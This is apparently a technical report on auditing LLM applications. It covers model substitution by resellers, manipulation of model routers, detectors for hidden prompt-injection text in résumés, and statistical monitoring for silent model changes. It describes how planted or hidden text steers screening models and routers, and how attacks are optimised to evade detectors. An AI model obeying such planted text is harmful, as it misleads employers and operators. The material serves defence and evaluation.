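Some companies, called resellers or relays, sell access to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can send a customer's request to a cheaper model than the one requested and keep the difference in price. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's September 2026 prices for GPT-6 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. At those prices, the contract application in the earlier cost example would cost $2,300 a month to run on Sol and $115 on Luna.

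The best evidence of harm comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied unofficial resellers that offer access to models in regions where the official services are unavailable. The study found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three in detail. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the medical exam questions in MedQA through the official API, but the model sold under that name answered about 37% correctly through each of the three resellers.

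That is a loss of nearly 47 points on what would be the core function of a medical application. The loss doesn't prove that the resellers used another model, because an unstable service or altered settings can also lower a score. The researchers compared the style of answers from 24 model connections with the style of answers from known models. Eleven connections (45.83%) failed this check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. The researchers say that even a match with a specific other model is evidence of substitution but not proof. The results don't extend to the 14 services they didn't test, or to resellers with open, documented arrangements.

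A supplier can also save money by compressing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Cai and colleagues compared full and compressed versions of several open models on standard benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for two sizes of Llama 3.

| Model | General knowledge | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 78.2% | 88.4% | 35.6% |
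| 70 billion, compressed | 77.8% | 87.5% | 35.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.8% | 65.4% | 20.4% |
| 8 billion, compressed | 62.3% | 61.6% | 15.2% |

Replacing the large model with the small one lowers scores by 15 to 23 points. Compressing the large model lowers them by less than a point on all three benchmarks, and the compressed version scored higher on a fourth, which has difficult science questions. Compression may have hurt the small model more, but the mathematics scores come from only four runs each. For a buyer who cares mainly about the core function, a smaller model is therefore much worse than a compressed one. Undisclosed compression may still break the contract, and it could do more damage on tasks that these benchmarks don't cover.

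A dishonest supplier doesn't have to replace the model for every request. If a share $\pi$ of the tasks goes to the substitute, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-\pi)\,a_{\text{full}}+\pi\,a_{\text{sub}}$$

Sending 20% of school arithmetic tasks to the small Llama 3 model instead of the large one lowers accuracy from 88.4% to 83.8%. That is almost 5 more wrong answers in every 100, but a test with 200 tasks could easily miss it.

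Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models usually named their family and developer but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A line in the system prompt often made a model claim a different identity. Programs trained to recognise a model by its style did no better than guessing at telling compressed models from full ones. Different answers to the same question don't prove that the model was substituted either. The researchers turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to copies of the same model at different suppliers, and the answers never exactly matched those from their local copy.

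The most useful comparison for a reviewer is to run the application's own tasks through both the reseller and the official API, with the same prompt and settings. Private tasks are better than a public benchmark because a reseller can recognise well-known questions and send only those to the real model. Miao and colleagues offer a statistical test that costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents for 250 requests on the four models they priced, but altered settings can also make an honest reseller fail it.

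A buyer can get stronger proof only if the supplier cooperates. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and certify which software and weights they used. Cai and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second than without this protection, and the first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. That slowdown seems small enough for many applications.

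Before running any of these tests, the buyer can check who runs the service and where it gets its models. Of the 17 resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*, 15 belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time the paper was written. A buyer who proves that such a reseller substituted a model might have nobody to claim a refund from.

### Routers that choose the model

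Some applications openly switch between models. A router estimates how difficult each request is, then sends easy ones to a cheap, weak model and hard ones to an expensive, strong one. Because the estimate depends on the input, someone who controls part of the input may be able to influence which model is used.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) demonstrated an attack that adds text to a query so that the router sends the query to the strong model instead of the weak one. This raises the operator's bill, and can improve the answers considerably if the weak model is much worse. When the researchers developed the text on one router and tried it on another, queries switched from the strong model to the weak one at an average rate of only 1.2%. Those downgrades were a side effect of an attack with a different aim, so the rate can't be used to estimate how often a deliberate downgrade would succeed.

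*RerouteGuard* (2026) tested three attack methods on four routers and reports an average success rate above 80%, which is strong evidence that attackers can manipulate routers. The rate covers rerouting in general, so quoting it as the chance of getting a weaker model would be misleading. The added text often worked by exploiting how routers judge complexity. To get a weaker model, an attacker would have to make a hard request look easy, which may be more difficult to do by adding text. The results are therefore only weak evidence that attackers can use routers to cause downgrades.

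The possible damage depends on how far apart the two models are. Suppose the strong model gets 92% of hard contracts right and the weak one 70%, and planted text raises the share of hard contracts that go to the weak model from 5% to 40%. If the text has no other effect and the rerouted contracts are typical, accuracy falls by

$$(0.40-0.05)\times(92-70)=7.7\text{ points}$$

If the log records which model answered each request, the reviewer can measure this with a paired test that compares the share of hard tasks sent to the weak model with and without the added text. Rerunning the altered tasks with the router fixed on the strong model separates the damage caused by routing from any effect the text has on the strong model itself.

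*RerouteGuard* also presents a detector, with a "detection accuracy" of 100% and an average false-positive rate below 4%. The 100% presumably means the share of attacks it caught, since a detector with false positives can't be 100% accurate overall. If 100 of 100,000 monthly requests were attacks, a 4% false-positive rate would flag nearly 4,000 legitimate requests along with the 100 attacks, so an operator who blocked every flagged request would refuse far more honest users than attackers.

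### Flaws, signs and checks

| Flaw | Typical sign | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or outdated criterion in the system prompt | Errors concentrate on one requirement | Compare the prompt with the core function, correct it and rerun the tasks |
| Conflicting instructions | The same input gets different verdicts on repeated runs | Test cases to which both apply, then remove each instruction in turn |
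| Harmful instruction about style or length | Answers leave out steps or details | Remove the line and rerun a broad set of tasks |
| Surplus tool | Calls that have nothing to do with the task | Count calls to each tool and rerun without it |
| Missing tool or document | Invented facts | List the facts each task needs and find their source |
| Outdated or duplicate document | Answers match a file but not the current facts | Log the retrieved passages and mark answers against an outside source |
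| Changed model version or default setting | Answers become faster, shorter or less accurate after a certain date | Compare the name and settings sent with the saved record, and rerun with the old ones if possible |
| Fault in a toolkit or in session memory | Forgetfulness or repetition, often after a pause | Send the same tasks straight to the API, and resume a test session after a long break |
| Fault on some of the supplier's servers | Some users get bad answers while others notice nothing | Repeat the tasks in fresh sessions over several days, and check the status page |
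| Smaller model under the same name | A broad loss of accuracy | Run private tasks through both the reseller and the official API |
| Compressed model under the same name | Often none | Ask for certification by the hardware, or use a statistical test on the outputs |
| Manipulated router | Hard tasks with added text go to the weak model | Log the model for each request and run a paired test |

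## Screening incoming documents for planted text

To catch a sentence that an applicant has hidden in a résumé, an operator can run a detector on each document before the base model reads it. A configuration review won't find such text. Most published detectors look for instructions to the model, but most of the text that applicants hide in résumés contains none. Some newer detectors look instead for text that a human reader can't see.

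### Detectors that read only the text

The fastest detectors are classifiers, small models trained on labelled examples to return a category. Meta's Prompt Guard is a common choice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a model with 86 million parameters, roughly a hundredth the size of the small open models in the earlier experiments. It has one label for jailbreaks and another for instructions planted in outside material.

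The injection label was unreliable. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Prompt Guard classed a plain greeting as an injection, and therefore counts only the jailbreak label. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) counts both labels, and Prompt Guard flagged 60% to 100% of its clean texts, depending on the task. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Prompt Guard 2 no longer has the injection label. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes Prompt Guard 2 as a detector of explicit jailbreaking techniques, so it is unlikely to flag a hidden list of skills.

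Prompt Guard can also process only 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts into segments. A résumé of 1,200 tokens needs three segments. If the software sends only the first one to the detector, it will miss anything planted at the end.

DataSentinel screens for planted instructions by testing whether a model follows them. For each document, the software picks a random seven-character key. It prompts a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the document. A model that follows an instruction in the document may fail to output the key, so the software flags the document if the key is missing.

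An ordinary model doesn't follow some planted instructions and still outputs the key, so the test misses them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be easier to mislead. In each round, they used a program to search for wording that would get a planted instruction past the detection model and still work on the application's own model. They then trained the detection model to leave out the key when given those texts and output it when given clean ones.

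On seven tasks, including spam detection and summarising, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It also caught most attacks adapted to evade it, but missed 87% of them when the application's task and the attacker's task were both to classify text as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacker then doesn't need to give the model an instruction, only data that leads it to a wrong answer. A job applicant who adds hidden text listing invented skills does much the same.

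A simpler method is to ask a general language model whether a text contains a prompt injection and, if so, which words belong to it. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this method, which they call *PromptArmor*, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated assistants for banking, travel and office work. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, PromptArmor wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean texts and missed 0.13% of those containing injections. It also did well against attacks that a program had optimised to evade it.

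These results depended on both the model and the question. GPT-3.5 had not learned the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the planted texts. Adding a definition cut this to 16% but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, flagged 63% of clean texts when run without reasoning and missed 76% of planted texts when run with it.

An operator can also have the screening model check for planted text in the same call that evaluates the document. Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, did this at the job site Indeed by adding a yes-or-no field for suspected manipulation to the model's answer. This avoids a second call, but the model filling in the field has also read the planted text and may already be following it. Their ten test texts all urged a high rating, so the experiment didn't test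 whether the field would catch a plain list of invented skills.

### Comparing the text with the page

All these detectors work on the extracted text, without its colour, size or position. Murray (2025) points out in *PhantomLint* that a text-only detector can't distinguish a hidden instruction from a visible one. So it may raise a false alarm on a research paper that openly discusses prompt injection and quotes examples.

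Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first looks for passages similar in meaning to a short list of suspicious phrases. For each match, it renders that part of the page as an image and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the visible words. OCR can sometimes read text that is too faint for people, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas beforehand. Any words in the file that OCR can't find on the page are probably hidden. This works however the author hid them. PhantomLint found the planted text in all 26 test documents, which covered nine hiding methods.

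On 3,402 documents, including academic papers, theses and CVs, PhantomLint had a false-positive rate of about 0.092%. But its phrase list consists mainly of orders and praise. A hidden list of programming languages would probably not match any of the phrases, so the tool would never compare it with the page. An operator could skip the phrase matching and compare every passage, but this would require more OCR.

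Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested how much a PDF's structure helps in detecting hidden instructions. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and made harmless counterparts with similar changes to the file. Prompt Guard missed most of the instructions when it received only the extracted text. Detectors that used only the structure did poorly at telling the malicious files from their harmless counterparts. A detector that combined text with structure ranked the malicious file as more suspicious than its counterpart in all 973 test pairs.

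A simple text classifier got a perfect score on the same test set but failed checks for shortcuts, probably because it had learned to recognise traces of how the researchers made the files. Anyone who tests a detector on documents they doctored themselves should therefore make similar harmless changes to other copies. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that their own detector would work as well on real documents.

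The comparison should also use the exact text the application receives. Murray notes that a common extraction tool ignores text in a switched-off layer of a PDF, but ChatGPT could read it. A detector that relied on that tool would miss hidden text that still reached the model.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) adds that the extracted text can differ from the page even when the file contains no hidden text. One technique it mentions is reordering, which makes software read the words in a different order than they appear on the page. A search for white or tiny type would miss this, and so would a detector that only looks for missing words, because every word is visible.

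### Two detectors for real résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports the largest test of page-based detection. Zhang and colleagues worked with the recruitment platform hireEZ, which supplied 196,682 résumés. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it now uses both of the study's detectors in its products.

Their Hybrid Cascade Detector first applies four rules to each piece of text in a PDF. It picks out:

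- type smaller than 4 points
- text whose colour is almost the same as the background
- areas whose pixels barely vary in brightness
- areas where less than 1.5% of the pixels contain ink

For the colour rule, the detector treats the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, as coordinates. White is 255 in all three. A very pale grey with 250 in all three is at a distance of

$$\sqrt{5^2+5^2+5^2}=8.7$$

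from white, well below the limit of 15, so the detector picks out grey text of this shade on a white page. The rules overlap, which means that text just outside one limit may still fall within another.

Decorative text and leftovers from file conversion can also match these rules, so a second stage checks the matches. A language model reads only the flagged extracts and decides whether each is an attempt to manipulate screening. About 2% of résumés reach this stage.

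The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer sends images of all the pages, along with the extracted text, to a vision-language model, which can read both. The model looks for extracted text that is missing from the images and judges whether somebody hid it deliberately. This can catch hiding methods that no rule covers, but the model sometimes reports that visible text is hidden, especially in long documents.

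Both detectors used GPT-5. The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost about $0.0001 per résumé, while page comparison took 24.82 seconds and cost $0.0134. Screening 200,000 résumés would cost about $20 with the rule-based detector and $2,680 with page comparison. Even the higher cost is small compared with paying people to check every file for hidden text.

### Checking the alerts by hand

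The researchers ran both detectors on the 83,277 résumés in the newer of their two datasets. Only 62,029 got a result from both, mostly because page comparison timed out on the others. The researchers say this happened mainly with unusually long résumés, such as those over 20 pages. The missing files make up a quarter of the dataset, which is a large share, and the results may not apply to them. In use, the page-comparison detector could compare one page at a time, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

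They then checked a sample of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Planted text confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks give the precision of each detector, which is the share of its alerts that were right. The rule-based detector flagged 517 + 276 = 793 résumés, and page comparison flagged 517 + 85 = 602:

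$$\frac{517+0.60\times 276}{793}=86.1\%\qquad \frac{517+41}{602}=92.7\%$$

Most alerts from either detector were therefore right. But the reviewers knew which passage a detector had flagged when they judged whether somebody had hidden it on purpose. Reviewers without that knowledge might have confirmed fewer alerts.

The evidence on missed cases is much weaker. The reviewers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no planted text. But if 3% of the unflagged résumés contained planted text, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The check therefore can't rule out as many as 1,800 missed cases, compared with the roughly 724 that the two detectors found together.

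The overlap between the detectors suggests a much smaller number. Page comparison caught 558 confirmed cases, and the rule-based detector found 517 of them, or 93%. If the rule-based detector found the same share of all planted résumés, the total would be about 737, and only about 13 would have escaped both detectors. This assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful because they use the same language model, so the true number of missed cases could be well above 13.

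### How common hidden text is

Zhang and colleagues used the rule-based detector to measure prevalence because it was much cheaper. It flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the newer dataset, which covers July 2024 to November 2025, and 0.91% in an older one that goes back to July 2019.

They call these figures a conservative lower bound, but the count also includes false alarms. If 86.1% of all the alerts were correct, about 1,750 résumés contained planted text, or 0.9%. Missed cases would raise that figure. "About 1%" is a reasonable summary but not strictly a minimum.

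Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer dataset and 95.7% in the older one. Hidden skills were the most common kind, and others were invented experience, copied job requirements and certificates. Only about 140 résumés in the two datasets, or one in 1,400, contained instructions to the model. A language model sorted the cases into these groups, and the paper reports no human check of its labels. However, the gap between the groups is too wide for a modest error rate to reverse.

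Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before LLM screening was common, presumably to influence recruiters' keyword searches. Much of what the study calls prompt injection is therefore an old trick that also works on LLM screening.

In the older dataset, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The newer dataset shows a similar fall, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025. The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one or two years, which fits the rise in 2024 but omits the later decline.

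The researchers think publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of discovery caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation. The detector's rules stayed the same throughout, so the measured rate would also have fallen if more applicants had started hiding text in ways the rules miss.

The number of résumés with hidden text kept growing. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article from Duke University, reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. The share fell by about a third over that time, so the total number of résumés must have grown roughly tenfold:

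$$7\times\frac{1.5}{1.0}=10.5$$

The sevenfold rise therefore comes mostly from growth in applications on one company's service. It matters to the people who check the alerts, but it isn't evidence that applicants were becoming more likely to cheat.

Differences between groups of applicants were small: in the newer dataset, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's. Zhang and colleagues warn against using such figures to judge individuals. There is also no need to, because a detector can check every applicant's file for a fraction of a cent each.

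Like most reports from real use, the study counts attempted downgrades but not how many succeeded, because the researchers had no records of hiring decisions and chose not to experiment on live applications.

### One résumé in a hundred

As with the router detector, false alarms can outnumber correct alerts because planted text is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of documents with planted text, $r$ the share of those that the detector finds, and $f$ the share of honest documents that it flags. The precision is then

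$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The combined detector in *CrackedPDFs* classified 95.9% of files correctly in a test where half contained planted text. If its error rate is the same for clean and doctored files, then in a pool of 10,000 résumés, 100 of them doctored, it would catch 96 doctored résumés but also flag 406 honest applicants. Fewer than one in five alerts would be correct, even though the detector's accuracy hasn't changed.

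Zhang and colleagues tested three general detectors at this realistic share of planted text, using 9,900 clean résumés and 100 with hidden text. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Detector | Planted résumés found | False alarms | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |

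A résumé that DataSentinel flags has a 0.9% chance of containing planted text, slightly lower than the 1% chance for a résumé picked at random from this set. An employer would therefore do slightly better by checking résumés at random than by checking the flagged ones.

PromptArmor and Prompt Guard raise few false alarms because they hardly flag anything. PromptArmor classified 9,902 of the 10,000 résumés correctly. A program that never flagged anything would get 9,900 right, so a buyer can't tell from 99% accuracy alone whether a detector catches planted text.

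The same detectors had very different results on other material.

| Detector | Test material | Honest texts flagged | Planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Short texts | 0–1% | 0–7% |
| DataSentinel | AgentDojo | 0.10% | 48.78% |
| DataSentinel | Résumés | More than 90% | 13% |
| PromptArmor | AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% |
| PromptArmor | Résumés | 0.05% | 93% |

DataSentinel's main problem was false alarms. Zhang and colleagues think that a long résumé makes a short planted passage hard to find, which could explain missed cases but not false alarms. Liu and colleagues trained DataSentinel on short news texts so that it would easily fail to repeat the key. It may therefore fail after any long document, with or without planted text, though nobody seems to have tested this.

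PromptArmor's low score is more likely due to the type of injection tested. AgentDojo contains orders, but about 90% of the flagged résumés in this dataset contained none. If the 100 test cases were typical, only nine or ten included an order. PromptArmor may have found most of these and missed nearly all the data injections. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break down the results by type.

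### Why the comparison favours the page-based detectors

The choice of test cases is a more serious problem. The 100 planted résumés all came from those that both of the study's own detectors had flagged and a person had confirmed, and the honest résumés came from those that neither detector had flagged. Both page-based detectors would therefore get a perfect score on this set, whatever they miss in practice.

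The selection also left out the harder cases. Based on the hand-checked rates, only one detector had flagged about 207 (29%) of the 724 résumés with planted text that the detectors found. A fairer test would use a random sample of résumés that people had checked without seeing any detector's output. Only 1% of files contain planted text, so this would take thousands of checks. Planting known text in honest résumés would take less work, as long as the testers hid it in ways that the detectors' developers hadn't chosen.

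These objections hardly affect DataSentinel's result. It flagged more than 90% of the résumés in which neither page-based detector found anything, and it is very unlikely that most of those contained planted text. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that DataSentinel doesn't suit long résumés and fairly good evidence that text-only detectors miss most hidden claims, but it can't show how much better the page-based detectors are.

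### Visible exaggeration and what to do with an alert

Neither text-only nor page-based detectors can catch an applicant who invents five years of experience and states it in ordinary black type. A text-only detector finds no instructions in the résumé, and a page-based detector finds no hidden text because the page matches the extracted text. The false claim can still have the same effect on the verdict as if it were hidden. To check whether it is true, the employer still has to contact a former employer or ask for the certificate.

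Hidden text can also be true. An applicant might add a hidden list of skills they really have, hoping to match more keywords. The employer may object to the concealment, but the screener's verdict could still be correct.

An alert is therefore a reason for a person to look at the file. At the rates in the study, the rule-based detector would flag about 128 of 10,000 résumés, 110 of them correctly. Checking all 128 at two minutes each would take a little over four hours. Checking the résumés that DataSentinel would flag from the same 10,000 would take more than 300 hours, and the reviewers would probably stop reading carefully long before they finished.

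Automatically rejecting every flagged résumé would exclude about 18 of every 10,000 applicants even though they had planted nothing. Some of the other 110 flagged applicants may not have known about the text, since Tianlong Chen, one of the study's researchers, told Duke that some may have used templates that already contained it. An employer can show the applicant the passage and ask about it, or assess the résumé without it.

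## Monitoring a deployed application for lost accuracy

After release, a supplier can replace the base model, or somebody can upload an outdated price list. To notice such faults, an operator has to keep measuring how often the application is right.

### A reference task set

A reference task set is a set of tasks with known answers that the operator reruns at intervals. The operator can start with the tasks from the clean half of a paired test. Because the tasks stay the same, a lower score suggests a change in the application rather than in the cases users bring.

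*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which advises researchers who label data with language models, recommends rerunning such a set whenever the supplier, model version or settings change. For long studies it also recommends periodic checks, for example quarterly, but that is too rare for a deployed application. Anthropic began to correct each of its six faults of 2025 and 2026 within 34 days, so any of them could have fallen between two quarterly runs. Running 60 tasks a day at different hours gives 420 a week and is more likely to reach a fault that affects only some servers.

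The number of tasks depends on the smallest fall worth noticing. Suppose accuracy goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance). If each period has different tasks, each needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 95% to 90%, this is $7.85\times 0.1375/0.05^2$, or about 430 tasks. Using the same tasks in both periods reduces the number needed, because each task is compared with itself, as in a paired test. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of answers turn from wrong to right by chance.

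| Fall in accuracy | Different tasks in each period | Same tasks in both |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 | 90 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 220 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 | 780 |
| 95% to 94.7% | 85,000 | 20,000 |

The reduction is smaller if the application's answers vary a lot between runs. If 3.5% of answers change from wrong to right by chance, as in the earlier rerun of 400 résumés, the 220 rises to about 370.

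*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of McNemar's test for this comparison. Suppose that, of 400 answers, 30 change from right to wrong and 14 change the other way. If both kinds of change were equally likely, 30 or more of the 44 changed answers would turn wrong only about 1.1% of the time, so the application has probably got worse. The paper applies the test to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some of its working data less precisely. Accuracy fell by only 0.79% over several benchmarks, but chance alone would produce a result that extreme only about 2 times in 100,000.

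They also suggest dropping tasks whose marks are unlikely to change, since those add cost but no information. This makes sense for detecting small losses from compression. It is riskier for a whole application, because a missing price list can make the application fail questions it had always answered correctly. Keeping some easy tasks helps detect such failures.

Repeating each task and averaging the results also reduces the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which two models are compared on 164 programming problems. The standard error is about 6 percentage points if the analysis ignores the pairing of answers by problem, 4 if it uses the pairing, and 1 to 2 if it also averages repeated answers. Repetition is more useful in monitoring than in a paired test for planted text, because a real change on these particular tasks is enough reason to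 investigate.

The test set is more useful if it also includes some tasks with known planted text, scored separately. If the application withstood 45 of 50 such texts at release but only 30 after an update, the update has made it easier to manipulate, even if its score on clean tasks is the same.

### False alarms from looking often

A weekly test at 5% significance will probably raise at least one false alarm in a year. If the tests were independent, the chance would be $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. False alarms are more frequent when the noise is underestimated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. With errors that far off, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate between 24% and 43%.

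A running score avoids the problem of repeated looks. It starts at 1, and the operator multiplies it by 1.3 for every answer that turns wrong and by 0.7 for every one that turns right. If nothing has changed, both kinds of turn are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. By a theorem in probability, the score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often somebody checks it, so 20 can serve as the alarm threshold. This method is slower to detect a real loss. The 30 answers that turned wrong and 14 that turned right above give a score of 17.8, just short of an alarm, but a second week like that would raise it to more than 300.

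This works only if each week has its own baseline run. If the operator compares every week with the same run, and the application happened to do unusually well in that run, the operator counts the same lucky result as new evidence of lost accuracy each time. Saving enough baseline runs at release avoids this.

The alarm is also worth testing. The operator can run the set on an unchanged copy of the application, which should not trigger the alarm, and on a copy with a much smaller base model, which should.

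### Audits of real cases

A fixed set of reference tasks gradually stops resembling the real work. For example, the employer may start hiring nurses as well as programmers, but the set contains no nurses. An audit avoids this problem by using recent cases. Experts mark a random sample of them without seeing the application's verdicts. The cases differ each month, so the larger numbers in the table apply. At ten minutes each, 430 cases take about 72 hours of expert time.

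An overall accuracy figure can hide a serious fault in one group. Suppose 5% of applicants have foreign degrees, and a change to the prompt lowers accuracy on their résumés from 95% to 65%. Overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, and detecting that drop would take about 3,800 random cases per period. If the operator sampled applicants with foreign degrees separately, a few dozen cases per period would be enough. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same in a simulation of a fault limited to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fault at any of the three sampling rates tried, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it.

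Labels from another model can reduce the experts' work, though perhaps not by much. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with model-generated ones to monitor a small question-answering model in a simulation. The error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method did so at about step 530.

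If a language model grades the application's answers, a change in that judge can look like a change in the application. Li's remedy is to have the current judge regularly re-grade a fixed set of old answers that people have already graded. Because the set is fixed, a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from a change in the judge.

Li tried this on two real changes to a judge. After a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a stricter marking prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second kind of task. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together, so it can miss an application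 that got worse at the same time. Once the judge is fixed, it should mark the recent answers again.

### Signals that need no right answer

Software can count refusals, measure answer length and record user corrections for every request, without experts. Detecting a rise in refusals from 3% to 6% takes about 750 requests per period, which a busy application handles in a day. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of published work, operators depend on such signals because correct answers often arrive late or never. The review also warns that the signals are better at revealing visible changes than at showing whether those changes do any harm.

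Refusals may rise because a filter has become stricter, or because users have started asking about something the application should decline. Shorter answers may mean that a contract reader is leaving out termination clauses, or that its answers have improved. Tracking answer length also won't detect a contract wrongly marked "compliant", because the label is the same length whether it is right or wrong.

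User corrections are closer to a measure of accuracy, but only where the user can recognise a mistake. A recruiter will probably notice an unfit candidate at interview but will never meet the good candidate whom the screener rejected, so that error produces no correction. A user who planted the attack text has no reason to complain.

For applications that return verdicts, the share of each verdict is another signal that is easy to track. If a screener's pass rate rises from 20% to 26%, about 770 applicants in each period are enough to detect the change. But the pass rate stays the same if the screener wrongly passes ten more people and wrongly rejects ten more.

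### Why average accuracy misses attacks on chosen cases

Suppose 1% of inputs contain planted text, and 30% of those texts turn a right answer into a wrong one. Overall accuracy falls by

$$0.01\times 0.30 = 0.003$$

or 0.3 points, from 95% to 94.7%. An audit would need about 85,000 marked cases in each period to detect this. A screener that reads 1,000 résumés a month would take seven years to collect them once. The 20,000 in the table doesn't apply, since a reference task set can reveal a configuration fault of that size but not attacks on other inputs.

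Monitoring average accuracy is therefore a good way to find configuration faults, at least the larger ones, but a very poor way to find attacks that target specific cases, which require checks on individual inputs or decisions.

An audit can still find an attack if someone reads the errors one by one. A random sample of 430 cases has a 73% chance of including at least one successful attack. A single attack would hardly affect the score, since it would add one wrong answer to about 20 ordinary errors. But an expert who asks why the screener passed that applicant, and reads the text that reached the model, might find the planted sentence.

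### Tests for a changed model

Several statistical tests can detect a changed model from its outputs, without requiring the operator to know the correct answers. The operator sends the test questions directly to the base model, since an application such as a résumé screener would refuse most of them. The tests also matter to auditors because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, a supplier's compliance documents may describe a model version the supplier no longer serves.

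*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether two sets of text come from the same model. In the main experiment, a model continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each. The test lines up two continuations of the same extract and counts the positions where they match. If continuations match at more positions within each set than between the sets, the sets probably come from different models. To estimate how easily chance could produce such a gap, a program shuffles the texts between the sets many times and measures the gap after each shuffle. To track one supplier, an operator can collect the first set at release and the second later.

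With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting compressed models and models that put a hidden statistical mark in their text. It detected most swaps to another model every time, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

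An application's output can change without getting worse. On a programming task, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. An alarm from any of these tests is therefore a reason to run the reference task set at once, but it isn't yet evidence of a downgrade.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some suppliers return in logarithmic form. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this ten times because the values vary a little from request to request even when the model is the same. Then they compare each token's average value with its earlier averages.

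The researchers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method reached 0.915 on a benchmark that included extremely small changes, such as a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned the probabilities. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 services. Two suppliers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, and both declined to give details.

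The same group's newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts where two answers are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the more probable answer, but when the two are this close, tiny rounding differences determine which one it chooses, so the answer varies. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the answer is then always the same.

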